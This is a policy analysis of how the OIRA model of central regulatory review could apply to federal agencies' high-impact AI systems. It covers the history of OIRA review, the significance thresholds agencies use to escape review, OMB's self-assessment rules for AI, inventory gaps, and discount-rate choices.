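# Centralized review offices as a model for government oversight of high-risk AI

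## Central review offices and the proposal for one over AI

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) is a small White House office that reviews US federal agencies' draft rules before the agencies publish them. These rules are regulations with the force of law, such as a limit on soot in the air or a test for who qualifies for a disability payment. OIRA belongs to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the Executive Office of the President that examines agencies' budget requests and sets policy for their use of artificial intelligence. OIRA is an example of a central review office, a body that checks the decisions of many agencies before those decisions take effect.

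Agencies now use AI in benefits processing, medical care and law enforcement, but no comparable office has to clear those systems before use. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo proposes one for the highest-stakes systems.

### Why check many agencies from one place

Each agency works from its own statutes and answers to its own constituencies, so two agencies can easily issue conflicting rules. Richard Revesz made coordination central to his defense of OIRA in *Managing Regulatory Review in the Biden Administration*, a lecture he gave in 2024 while running the office. Recent statutes and White House initiatives often require several agencies to act together. The number of presidential policy offices has also grown, from seven in 1981 to fifteen in 2024, and without a single manager an agency could get conflicting instructions from them. A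 central office can also hold agencies to a common method, for counting a rule's costs and benefits, for instance, so that each doesn't have to invent its own.

Political accountability is the more contested reason. Voters elect the president but not the officials who write rules, and OIRA lets the president see those rules while there is still time to change them. Critics saw this as a way around Congress, which had given the power to make rules to the agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking* (2011) recounts a 1985 dispute over ethylene oxide, a hospital sterilizing chemical suspected of causing cancer. The Department of Labor had decided not to pursue a proposed exposure standard, reportedly at OMB's behest. Five House committee chairmen filed a brief in the resulting lawsuit, accusing OMB of usurping Congress's authority.

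A central office can also provide a second opinion. OIRA observed in 2001 that by the time an agency submits a rule, the proposal may have "strong institutional momentum" behind it, and the people who wrote it may not want to hear about problems. An outside reviewer has no such attachment to the proposal, but also knows less about the subject. Critics in the 1980s complained that OIRA lacked the technical expertise to tell agencies what their rules should contain. This complaint applies at least as strongly to AI.

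Revesz was defending an office he led, but his view on coordination has independent support. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, concluded in 1988 that presidential review could improve coordination and resolve conflicts among agencies. It added that such review does not displace an agency's legal responsibilities.

### From paperwork to rules

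Congress created OIRA in the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 to limit the forms and reports that agencies demand from the public. Under the act, an agency generally needs OIRA's approval before it collects information. The act gave OIRA no authority over the rest of a rule's content. President Reagan added that authority in February 1981 with Executive Order 12291, which required most agencies to send their draft rules to OMB before publication. For major rules, they also had to send a regulatory impact analysis, a written estimate of the costs and benefits of the rule and its alternatives. OIRA's power over paperwork therefore comes from a statute, while its power over rules comes from presidential orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) traces this split in detail.

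Revesz argues that central review began before Reagan, contrary to the common account. Franklin Roosevelt set up a Central Statistical Board in 1933 to coordinate agencies' demands for information, Nixon had OMB circulate environmental and safety rules among agencies from 1971, and Carter ordered economic analysis of the costliest rules in 1978. The Congressional Research Service lists much the same predecessors from Nixon onward but still finds a real change in 1981. Carter's reviewers filed their comments during the public comment period, where anyone could read them. Reagan's order let OIRA intervene before publication and hold up a rule until the agency had answered its concerns, and did not require OIRA to disclose what it had asked for.

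Under President Clinton, the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993) kept centralized review but limited it to "significant" rules, broadly those with large economic effects or novel legal and policy questions. The order, which still governs the process in amended form, also set deadlines and required some disclosure. The number of rules reviewed fell from between 2,000 and 3,000 a year to between 500 and about 700. For most of this history, review did not cover the independent regulatory agencies, commissions to which Congress had given some independence from the president. The White House's *Executive Order 12866 (amended by EO 14215)* (2025) extended review to them.

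### One draft rule, from submission to publication

Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to limit a pollutant from power plants. Its staff may informally show OIRA an early draft, which is common for very large rules and rules with a legal deadline. The formal review starts when EPA sends OIRA a package with the draft rule, supporting documents and a transmittal form. A docket librarian at OIRA logs the package and passes it to a desk officer, the analyst who will handle the review.

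The desk officer reads the draft and consults OMB's budget officials, who must sign off before the review can finish. If the rule's annual effect on the economy would exceed a set threshold, a government economist helps examine the impact analysis. OIRA may also send the draft to other White House offices, such as the Council on Environmental Quality, and to other departments with a stake in it. For a power plant rule, it would probably consult the Department of Energy, which might object that the compliance date would close plants faster than they can be replaced.

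These comments go back to EPA, and weeks of emails, calls and meetings follow while EPA redrafts. If the staffs cannot agree, according to Revesz, OIRA takes the dispute to more senior officials, and if necessary to the president, until someone decides.

OIRA has 90 calendar days for most reviews, though it sometimes asks an agency to withdraw and resubmit a rule, which restarts the review period. It can conclude that the rule is consistent with the executive order, with or without changes, or return it with a letter asking the agency to reconsider. The order does not give OIRA formal power to approve or disapprove rules. But the Congressional Research Service reports that agencies very rarely publish a rule OIRA has returned, so in practice a favorable conclusion works as clearance.

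EPA can then publish the proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The public normally gets at least 60 days to comment on a significant rule. EPA considers the comments, revises the text and sends the final version to OIRA for a second review that works the same way. EPA publishes the final rule, which power plants must obey, only after that review.

### How agencies' AI gets approved now

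OMB writes the requirements for AI, and the agencies apply them to themselves. The current requirements come from OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum of March 2024, but Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, found more continuity than change in the governance structure. Friedler contributed to the earlier memorandum and might be inclined to see its influence, but the two texts support this finding. Both require agencies to have chief AI officers, apply minimum safeguards to risky uses, and stop using AI that does not meet them.

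A benefits agency that wants a model to help decide disability claims, for example, determines for itself whether the use is "high-impact AI". OMB defines this as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, health, safety or access to government services. If the use qualifies, the agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the staff who use it and, where appropriate, give claimants a human review and a way to appeal. A reviewer from the same agency who took no part in developing the system must examine the assessment, and another agency official then signs to accept the risk. The agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more safeguards after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

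OMB learns about much of this afterwards. Agencies report a waiver within 30 days of granting it, publish compliance plans, and submit a list of their AI uses, called an AI use case inventory, at least once a year. OMB can ask for more, and it chairs a council of the chief AI officers. Agencies do not have to wait for OMB's answer before deploying AI, though they must wait for OIRA's before publishing a significant rule.

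Much therefore depends on how agencies themselves interpret "high-impact." OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including pre-employment screening for federal jobs when AI is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, said that AI that supports applicant evaluation is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions can be consistent if a human makes the decision and gives the AI's output little weight, but no outside reviewer has to confirm that this happens. Across the government, agencies decided that 110 uses on OMB's presumed list did not meet the definition, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

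The consolidated inventory, which OMB last updated in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them, about 12 percent, as high-impact, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of those, as Government Executive reported in *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total is a loose measure of AI in operation because it includes plans and pilots, and roughly 9 percent of the entries are retired systems. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818. The inventory also omits uses by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which do not report. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can certify that they have some kinds of off-the-shelf commercial use without listing each one, unless the use is high-impact.

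Growth figures are even less reliable. Government Executive reported a rise of 105 percent over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69 percent. The figures differ because Government Executive started from 1,757 uses and Brookings from about 2,130, judging by its percentages. Part of the rise also comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to report research uses it had previously left out.

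The figure of 445 gives a first indication of the caseload a central office would face. It is of the same order as the number of rules OIRA reviews in a year, but it is a total that includes systems already running, not a count of new cases per year.

### Caputo's proposal

Caputo's case for central review begins with the courts. He argues that government needs experts to handle technical problems, but that judges, legislators and the public struggle to follow what experts do. Administrative law has dealt with this by checking procedure, so a court that cannot judge an air pollution model can still ask whether the agency kept a record and gave reasons. For AI, Caputo proposes a new kind of record, the Model and System Dossier. It would set out what a system is for, how much it influences decisions, where its data came from, how it performed in tests and for which groups of people, how the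 agency monitors it, what has changed since deployment, and which official is responsible. If an agency kept this file and met defined audit standards, courts would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable, though challengers could still win by pointing to a specific flaw.

A court can confirm that the file exists but cannot tell whether it is accurate, so somebody has to audit the systems. Caputo would start with audit units inside each agency, though he concedes that they may lack independence or share the blind spots of the teams they review. OMB's current requirement of an independent reviewer within the agency has the same limitation. He would add outside auditors such as the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, and the inspectors general. He also wants central review of the systems that matter most, which he calls "the AI analog to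 OIRA review of significant regulations."

Such an office would review a system if its results reach many people, if it makes or "significantly influence[s]" high-stakes decisions, or if an agency uses it in a sensitive field such as policing, immigration or public benefits. A website chatbot that answers common questions would not need review. The phrase "significantly influence" is broader than OMB's "principal basis", so the caseload could well exceed the 445 uses that agencies now class as high-impact. As a side benefit, Caputo expects that an office that sees systems from many agencies could spot common problems and spread solutions.

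Caputo says it is "unclear" where the office should sit. He suggests that OIRA could do the work or that OMB could set up a new unit for it, and either would need technical staff. His proposal for the office is a single paragraph and leaves out much of the design. He does not specify who would decide that a system crosses the threshold, how long a review could take, whether the office could block a deployment or only advise against it, or how much of its work the public would see. OIRA's history is relevant to each of these questions.

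An obvious objection is that the proposal adds procedure to a government that already has too much of it. Caputo himself gives an example of the problem. A recent revision of the national standard for fine soot took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. His main answer is that the cost of oversight might grow more slowly than the complexity of what it covers, because an audit of one system can serve for every decision made with it and auditors can automate parts of the work. He accepts that if audit costs rise in step with complexity, the Dossier becomes one more layer of paperwork and the proposal fails. His claim about costs can be tested, but nobody has yet run such a regime.

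### A fixed text and a changing product

OIRA's procedure depends on rules being fixed texts. The agency publishes the words that OIRA clears, and they stay the same until the agency goes through the process again. An AI system can change after approval, so the version that a reviewer approves in March may not be the one that handles claims in September. The agency may retrain it, or the vendor may replace the underlying model. Even a system that no one alters can start making errors when circumstances change. Caputo's example is a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may perform poorly on cases of long COVID.

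OMB's memorandum defines a "significant modification" as one that makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading, and agencies must plan for reassessment when one occurs. Caputo goes further and would treat some updates as legal events. An update would count as a "material model change" if it significantly altered outcomes, the reasoning behind them or the population affected. For example, a retrained model might approve the same share of disability claims as before but rely on medical evidence instead of work history, so claimants would need to prepare their cases differently. Caputo would have the agency update the Dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. This would be less demanding than a full rulemaking, but the agency could not make the change silently.

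Agencies also reinterpret their rules, and in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the Supreme Court held that courts cannot require public comment when an agency changes an interpretive rule. But the text of the regulation stays in place, so anyone can compare it with what the agency is doing. When a vendor updates a model, there is no comparable record unless somebody keeps a log.

Reviewers would also have to work differently. A desk officer can read a draft rule and argue with its reasoning, but nobody can read a large model that way, so a reviewer has to measure what the system does or trust measurements from the agency or the vendor. According to Brookings, when a database query in older software gives a strange result, administrators can trace the logic step by step, but the reasons for an AI system's recommendation to deny a benefit may be hard to explain or even reproduce.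 An office that copied OIRA's procedure exactly would be approving the system only as it was at the time of review, based on tests run by others.

### Agencies' systems and companies' models

All of this concerns AI that agencies themselves use. OMB's memorandum excludes regulation of non-agency AI, so it does not cover government review of the models that private companies build and release. A president can order executive agencies to submit their plans to the White House, but requiring a company to hold back a product until officials cleared it would need some other legal authority.

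Reviewing agencies' AI overlaps with reviewing companies' models when agencies buy AI from vendors. According to Brookings, contractors developed about 63 percent of the systems in the 2025 inventory for which the developer was listed, either alone or with agency staff. An agency that cannot see a vendor's code or data must test the system by other means, such as querying it and studying its outputs. The agency has to establish whether the system suits a particular job and the people that job affects, while a reviewer of the company's model would have to consider everything that any customer might do with it. The same commercial model might be acceptable for summarizing research papers and unacceptable for screening asylum claims, so a central office for agencies' AI would have to judge those uses separately.

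## Which decisions must be sent for review

OIRA reviews a draft rule only if the rule is "significant". Under Executive Order 12866, as the Congressional Research Service sets out, a rule is significant if it may do any of the following:

- affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year, or materially harm a sector of the economy, jobs, the environment, public health or safety, or state, local or tribal governments
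- conflict seriously with something another agency has done or plans to do
- materially change the budgetary effect of entitlements, grants, user fees or loan programs, or the rights and duties of the people who receive them
- raise novel legal or policy issues arising from legal mandates, the president's priorities or the principles in the order

A rule that meets the economic test is "economically significant", and the agency must write a regulatory impact analysis for it. A rule that meets only the other tests still goes to review but does not need that analysis.

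The agency applies the tests first, sending OIRA a list of the rules it plans and marking those it considers significant. An unmarked rule goes ahead without review unless OIRA's administrator overrules the agency. *OIRA Avoidance* (Cohen, 2011), a *Harvard Law Review* note that draws on interviews with two former OIRA officials, gives an example. Sally Katzen, who ran OIRA from 1993 to 1998, learned from the *Washington Post* that the Department of Agriculture planned to require new labels on meat and poultry. The rule would clearly cost far more than $100 million. OIRA told the department to withdraw the rule or submit it for review, and the department promptly submitted it.

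The $100 million threshold dates from Reagan's 1981 order, and Clinton kept it in 1993. Katzen told Cohen that OIRA had checked pending rules before Clinton's order took effect and found few near the line, because most would cost either far less or several hundred million dollars. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in April 2023, according to Crews (2026) in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual survey from a think tank that campaigns against regulation. Biden's order also called for adjusting the figure every three years for economic growth. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*. The threshold is again $100 million, according to OIRA's running list of pending rules, *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). Consumer prices have more than tripled since 1981, so the threshold now covers rules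 that are much smaller in real terms than those Reagan's order covered.

### How an agency can avoid review

Agencies have good reasons to keep a rule away from OIRA. Donald Arbuckle, a career official who served as acting administrator under Clinton and George W. Bush, told Cohen that impact analyses were expensive and often of little value to the agencies that wrote them. Review also added a lot of time, and in the early years some rules "disappeared" at OMB.

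An agency could split a $150 million rule into two $75 million rules. It could also pick the low end of a range of cost estimates, which Arbuckle thought EPA was especially good at. Or it could write the rule so that nobody can estimate the cost. In 1988, as the Department of Health and Human Services was finishing a rule that required federally funded family planning programs to be separate from abortion services, commenters argued that the rule needed an impact analysis. The department replaced its fixed requirement for separation with a case-by-case test, then argued that the costs were too speculative to trigger an impact analysis.

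An agency may also be able to act without writing a rule. Cohen reads the executive order's definition as covering only rules that go through public notice and comment. That reading excludes case-by-case decisions and guidance documents, in which an agency explains how it interprets the law without formally binding anyone. Presidents have sometimes extended review to important guidance, but guidance remains an obvious alternative to a rule.

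The legal scholar Jennifer Nou has suggested that agencies might also avoid scrutiny by bunching their rules into the last days of an administration, when OIRA is too distracted to examine them closely. Acs and Cameron (2013) discuss both this tactic and rule-splitting in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect and "OIRA Avoidance" in the Agencies?*, but they tested only for rule-splitting.

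### Whether agencies do avoid it

Cohen's two interviewees disagreed about whether agencies understated costs deliberately. Arbuckle thought they did, but that wanting to keep their credibility with OIRA stopped them from doing it every time. Katzen attributed most cases to miscalculation and said agencies seldom succeeded in avoiding review while she was in charge. They may have disagreed partly because they served at different times. Much of Arbuckle's experience was under Reagan's order, when agencies had to submit nearly every rule and the dispute was over which ones needed an impact analysis.

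To test this, Cohen checked how three agencies had first classified rules that OIRA reviewed as economically significant between 2000 and 2010. OIRA had raised the classification of 16 of 78 rules from EPA, 3 of 10 from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and 4 of 22 from the Department of the Interior. The four Interior rules concerned oil and gas royalties, oil shale, offshore energy and abandoned mines, all more likely to cause a political fight than the annual rules on hunting migratory birds, which OIRA never reclassified.

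This pattern is consistent with both deliberate avoidance and ordinary revision. Cohen counted rules whose significance the agency had first listed as undetermined, and cost estimates often change as a draft develops. OIRA also lowered the classification of five EPA rules. The larger problem is that Cohen could count only rules that reached OIRA, so the data exclude any rule whose cost an agency understated without anyone noticing.

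Acs and Cameron looked for avoidance in the total number of rules instead. If agencies split rules to escape review, the agencies OIRA reviews most heavily should start fewer large rules and more small ones. They counted the rules that 18 executive agencies and seven independent commissions started in each two-year Congress from 1995 to 2010, and calculated the share of each agency's major rules that OIRA had reviewed.

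A simple comparison would have been misleading because a president who dislikes regulation can change both OIRA and the leadership of the agencies, and either change could lead an agency to write fewer rules. The independent commissions helped Acs and Cameron estimate the effect of review on its own, because presidents appointed the commissioners but OIRA did not review their rules in those years.

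Acs and Cameron found no detectable effect of heavy review on the number of economically significant rules. The estimate was negative, as the avoidance theory predicts, but smaller than its standard error. Heavily reviewed agencies did start more of the smaller rules. Splitting large rules to avoid review would produce that increase, along with a drop in economically significant rules. The increase was no longer statistically significant when Acs and Cameron left out either rules with legal deadlines or the agencies that write the most rules. They concluded that there was no clear-cut evidence of avoidance.

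Their test could easily have missed it, though. The average agency started only about two economically significant rules per Congress, so even a large effect would be hard to see. The data come from the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of planned rules, which would not show an agency switching to guidance. Acs and Cameron also relied on the agencies' own labels for each rule's importance. And if all agencies avoided review about equally, comparing them would reveal little.

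Even Katzen accepted that agencies have an incentive to avoid review. How often they act on it is unknown, because neither study could observe a rule that an agency had kept from OIRA.

### When AI counts as high-impact

For AI, the agency both proposes and decides the label. OMB's full definition covers effects on civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets, including classified information. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and the effect must be legal, material, binding or significant. A system can qualify even if a human makes the final decision.

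OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by visa and asylum applicants, deciding who gets federal benefits, detecting benefit fraud, and controlling vehicles or robots that could seriously injure someone. But the presumption applies only where the AI is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can still conclude that a use on the list does not qualify. An agency official must then give written reasons to the chief AI officer, who can overturn the conclusion. The agency must publish a summary, and OMB can ask for the documentation. The memorandum describes no way for OMB to overrule the agency, although OIRA can overrule an agency on a rule.

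OMB gives no way to measure whether an output is a "principal basis" for a decision. Suppose a model flags benefit claims as possibly fraudulent and an investigator decides what to do. If the investigator dismisses half of the flags, the model is one source of information among several, but if the investigator accepts 98 percent of them, the flags in effect determine the outcome. An agency does not have to check how often investigators accept the flags before it decides whether they are a principal basis.

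A waiver is for systems that the agency accepts are high-impact. The chief AI officer must base it on a risk assessment specific to that system and its context, cannot delegate the decision, must certify each year that the waiver is still valid, and must track all waivers centrally. The agency must also publish a summary of each one. An agency that wants to avoid the safeguards has little reason to ask for a waiver, because deciding that the use is not high-impact is considerably less work, removes all the safeguards, and requires no yearly certification. For a use outside the 15 categories, the agency does not have to write down why it did not apply the high-impact label.

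Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, but OMB does not say how large or long a pilot can be. OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only rules written by humans, so a benefits agency could avoid the memorandum's requirements by replacing a trained model with a hand-written points formula, even if the formula turned down the same people.

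### What agencies leave out

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use or plan to use, and the department relies on the agencies to identify their own systems. California's definition is broader than OMB's. It covers any system that assists or replaces human discretion in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as those on jobs, health care or criminal justice.

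According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the department asked 204 agencies for the first inventory, 198 answered, and none reported a high-risk system. (The document also gives the number of answers as 197.) Yet, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out, the state was known to use algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend. Its employment department had also used a fraud detection system that paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

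The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six systems in use. The corrections department reported three, including COMPAS, which assesses prisoners' rehabilitation needs, and a score that predicts the risk of a new felony arrest. Prisoners with the highest risk score cannot enter the state's community reentry programs. The other three were a fraud detection system for unemployment claims and two products used by the California State University, one that monitors exams and one that detects AI-written text. Several of the six systems were not new. Corrections officials had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

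By then the department had added a check, but it could not find systems that agencies had failed to report. Staff interviewed the agencies that reported a high-risk system to confirm that it met the definition. Six other agencies, including the Department of Transportation, withdrew their reports after reassessing their systems. The department describes no similar interviews with agencies that reported nothing, though they could send in a late answer. In a CalMatters opinion article (2026), outside campaigners on the issue say they requested the records behind the first inventory and received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency's name. The department's own account supports their main complaint, since it shows that each agency was responsible for its own answer.

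Officials may have left these systems out by mistake, because they misunderstood the definition or did not think of a familiar scoring tool as an automated decision system. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) cites an earlier review of federal AI inventories, which found that nearly half of agencies had also left out known uses of machine learning. The review's suggested causes included a lack of training and resources. An honest mistake has the same result as concealment, however, and agencies have more reason to conceal a system when reporting it brings testing and possible delay.

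Federal money can also pay for AI that no agency has to report as its own, because OMB's memorandum does not apply to grants. Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 notices inviting grant applications from federal agencies other than defense and intelligence between 2009 and 2024. They searched for AI terms, read the matches and found 407 notices that funded AI or encouraged its use. Of these, 25 involved settings similar to those OMB treats as high-impact. In 2016, for example, the Justice Department's research institute sought projects that would use AI to predict reoffending among people on probation or parole. Only nine of the 407 notices set conditions or review criteria specific to AI.

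These figures are rough. Many agencies do not upload their full notices, the two largest research funders are missing, and a notice that mentions AI does not prove that anyone used it. Bateyko and Levy also describe a case where the gap mattered. Public housing officials bought security cameras with federal grants meant to reduce crime, then used them to watch tenants, in some places with facial recognition, and to find lease violations that could justify evictions. When members of Congress complained, the Department of Housing and Urban Development replied that the officials had broken no rules, but it later banned automated surveillance in future grants. A review office limited to systems that agencies operate would not have reviewed the cameras, and an agency could avoid review by funding a state to run a project.

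### Choosing a trigger for an AI office

An AI review office could continue to rely on agencies' own labels. This would require few resources, and agency staff know better than anyone how they use a system's output. But the office could not tell when an agency had mislabeled a system. Checking only the systems that agencies report, as California did, can remove mistaken entries but does not find systems that agencies failed to report.

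A fixed list of uses would leave less to the agency's judgment. If the list included "any system that scores prisoners or parolees", California's corrections department could hardly have answered no. The list would have to describe what a system does, not how heavily staff rely on it, or agencies could make the same argument they now make about "principal basis". Even a good list has gaps. The California Department of Technology notes, for instance, that the areas named in its state's law leave out taxes. New uses can also appear without a new purchase, as when an agency buys an assistant to draft letters and staff start summarizing asylum files with it. Broader wording would catch more of these cases but also send the office many trivial ones. OIRA had this problem before 1993, when agencies had to submit every rule.

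The office could also have the power to call in any system for review. This would cover uses that nobody foresaw when the list was written, and it would make clever labelling less worthwhile, because a system that narrowly escaped the list could still face review. OIRA's tests without a dollar figure serve this purpose for rules. Katzen told Cohen that Clinton's order included them so that OIRA could review controversial rules without having to review every rule. Her disputes with agencies were mostly about those tests and seldom about the $100 million threshold.

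A call-in power only works if the office knows that a system exists. Agencies have to publish rules before enforcing them, but they can start using an AI system without telling anyone outside. Agencies would also face more uncertainty, since the office might call in a system after they had paid for it. And officials could use the power selectively. Acs and Cameron found that under George W. Bush, OIRA reviewed agencies with liberal missions, such as EPA and the Department of Education, especially heavily. Cohen raises the opposite possibility, that a president could tell OIRA not to review a rule that important supporters want.

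The best design would probably combine these. A fixed list would settle most cases, and agencies would have to ask the office for exemptions instead of granting their own. The office could also call in anything not on the list. It would need to look for mislabelled systems too, and could do so by checking a random sample of the uses that agencies consider ordinary. The latest federal inventory has 3,166 uses that agencies did not class as high-impact. If the office checked 100 of these and found five that should have been classed as high-impact, the best estimate of the total mislabelled would be about 160. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 360, but no comparable estimate exists for OIRA's rules.

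The sample would still miss any system that an agency had left out of the inventory, as California's corrections department did with COMPAS. To find those, the office would need other sources, such as purchasing records, grant agreements and complaints from the people affected.

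## The standard that reviewers apply

Under Executive Order 12866, OIRA checks whether a draft rule is consistent with the law, the president's priorities and the order's own principles. The central principle is that an agency should adopt a rule only if its benefits "justify" its costs. Reagan's 1981 order (reproduced at OMB.report) required that benefits "outweigh" costs. The newer wording leaves more room for effects that can't be given a dollar value, which the White House told agencies to count too. Agencies must also consider not regulating at all. Unless a statute requires otherwise, they should choose the alternative with the greatest net benefits, including effects on equity.

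For economically significant rules, the main evidence is the regulatory impact analysis. The agency describes what would probably happen without the rule, estimates how each alternative would change that, and puts dollar values on as many of the changes as it can. For an air pollution rule, it might estimate how many asthma attacks and early deaths the rule would prevent, then multiply each number by a dollar value. OMB's Circular A-4 explains how to do this, and OIRA's analysts use it to check the agency's work.

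### How the discount rate changes the result

Many rules cost money now and bring benefits decades later. To compare the two, agencies convert future amounts into today's money with a discount rate. At a rate r, a benefit that arrives in t years is worth its future value divided by (1 + r)^t. Suppose a rule costs $300 million now and brings a single benefit of $1 billion in 30 years:

| Discount rate | Value today of the benefit | Benefit minus cost |
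|---|---|---|
| 7% | $131 million | –$169 million |
| 3% | $412 million | +$112 million |
| 2% | $552 million | +$252 million |

The rule fails at 7 percent and passes at the other two rates. It breaks even at about 4.1 percent.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 called for agencies to use both 3 and 7 percent. The lower rate came from the return on long-term government debt and the higher one from the return on private investment, which a rule might displace. In November 2023, OMB replaced the 3 percent rate with 2 percent and dropped the 7 percent rate, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. For effects in the distant future, the rate fell gradually to 1.1 percent. The rule in the example would have passed at only one of the 2003 rates, but it would have passed at the 2023 rate. A rule that cost $500 million for the same benefit would have failed at both old rates and passed at the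 new one.

On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version of Circular A-4 (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025), and OMB did so in February. Judging by the dates in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version had applied to proposed rules for only about eleven months. Either the 2023 revision or the 2025 restoration could reverse the verdict on a rule without any new evidence about the rule's effects.

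OMB lowered the rate because the return on government debt had fallen. Its draft proposed 1.7 percent, the average return over the previous 30 years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* called this an ethical choice and compared the method to drawing a number out of a hat. The comparison goes too far, because market returns show something about how people trade present money for future money. But they cannot determine how much people today owe to people not yet born.

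*Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (Blomquist 2024) collects a more practical objection from OMB's peer reviewers. Joseph Aldy considered a lower rate reasonable but had concerns about using only one. Cary Coglianese warned that a single rate would give a false sense of precision. If an agency shows its results at several rates, readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the rate.

### When the president's priorities decide

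A change to the discount rate affects every rule with distant benefits. A president can also change how agencies treat one particular benefit. One example is the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Biden administration's figure was $190 (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). Jeffrey Clark, OIRA's acting administrator, withdrew it in May 2025. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as their statutes plainly required. Even if court rulings required an agency to estimate the amount of emissions, it was not to put a dollar value on them.

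Suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and prevents a million tons of emissions. At $190 a ton, its net benefit is $90 million. Under Clark's guidance, the analysis would show a $100 million cost and no climate benefit in dollars.

Clark's stated reason was uncertainty about future economic growth, population and technology, and about whether humans are changing the climate at all. Scientists have settled the last question, but the other uncertainties do make any single figure doubtful, which is a good reason to use a range of values. Leaving the value out has the same effect on the total as setting it to zero, which is not a cautious estimate of the damage. Clark's instruction to do the minimum the law requires also follows more from the president's energy policy than from any problem with the estimates.

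EPA made a similar change in January 2026. In its analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, it stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing fine soot and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). EPA said its earlier figures had given "a false sense of precision", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped From EPA Assessments*. Coglianese had the same worry about the discount rate but wanted agencies to show more figures, whereas EPA removed the ones it had.

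An EPA spokesperson told The Republic that not putting a dollar value on a health effect is different from not considering it. The executive order does let agencies weigh effects that have no dollar value, but a reader would see a precise cost to industry next to a paragraph about health. The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that business groups had a narrower complaint, that EPA gave too much weight to reductions in soot when it set limits on other pollutants, such as mercury. EPA could have addressed that complaint by listing the direct and incidental benefits separately.

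Courts may not do much to stop this. Jeff Holmstead of Bracewell, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, told NPR that EPA has to consider both costs and benefits but that the courts have not settled how.

Stuart Shapiro, an OIRA analyst from 1998 to 2003, writes in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that when an analysis conflicted with what the president wanted, the president's preference almost always won. He gives no count of cases. He adds that earlier presidents at least tried to respect the norm that analysis leads to better rules.

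### How good the analyses are

In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley (2007) scored 74 analyses of environmental rules from the Reagan, first Bush and Clinton administrations on whether they contained basic information, such as estimates of costs and benefits and a comparison of alternatives. About 70 percent gave no figure for net benefits, which a benefit-cost analysis is meant to estimate. Quality varied widely between analyses and showed no clear trend across administrations.

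Jerry Ellig, Patrick McLaughlin and John Morrall (2013), in *Continuity, Change, and Priorities*, studied economically significant rules that agencies proposed from 2008 to 2010. Reviewers scored each rule from 0 to 5 on 12 criteria, which covered the quality of the analysis and whether the agency seemed to have used it. Quality was generally low, and rules about federal spending and revenue scored much lower than others.

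Ellig and his co-authors also found that agencies with a conservative reputation tended to produce better analyses under Obama, while liberal ones did so under Bush. They inferred that an agency close to the president's priorities could get its rules approved with weaker analysis. Agencies out of favor may instead have expected a harder review and prepared for it. Either way, how a rule was treated seems to have depended partly on which agency wrote it.

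The second study's scoring involved judgment, and the study came from a project at the Mercatus Center, a research center that favors free markets. Neither study tested whether the agencies' estimates were correct, and a complete analysis can still contain wrong numbers. Rewriting the instructions may not help much. *Guidance Is Not Enough*, a comment on the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, identifies barriers to carrying out best practice as a major concern.

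### New rules, repeals and doing nothing

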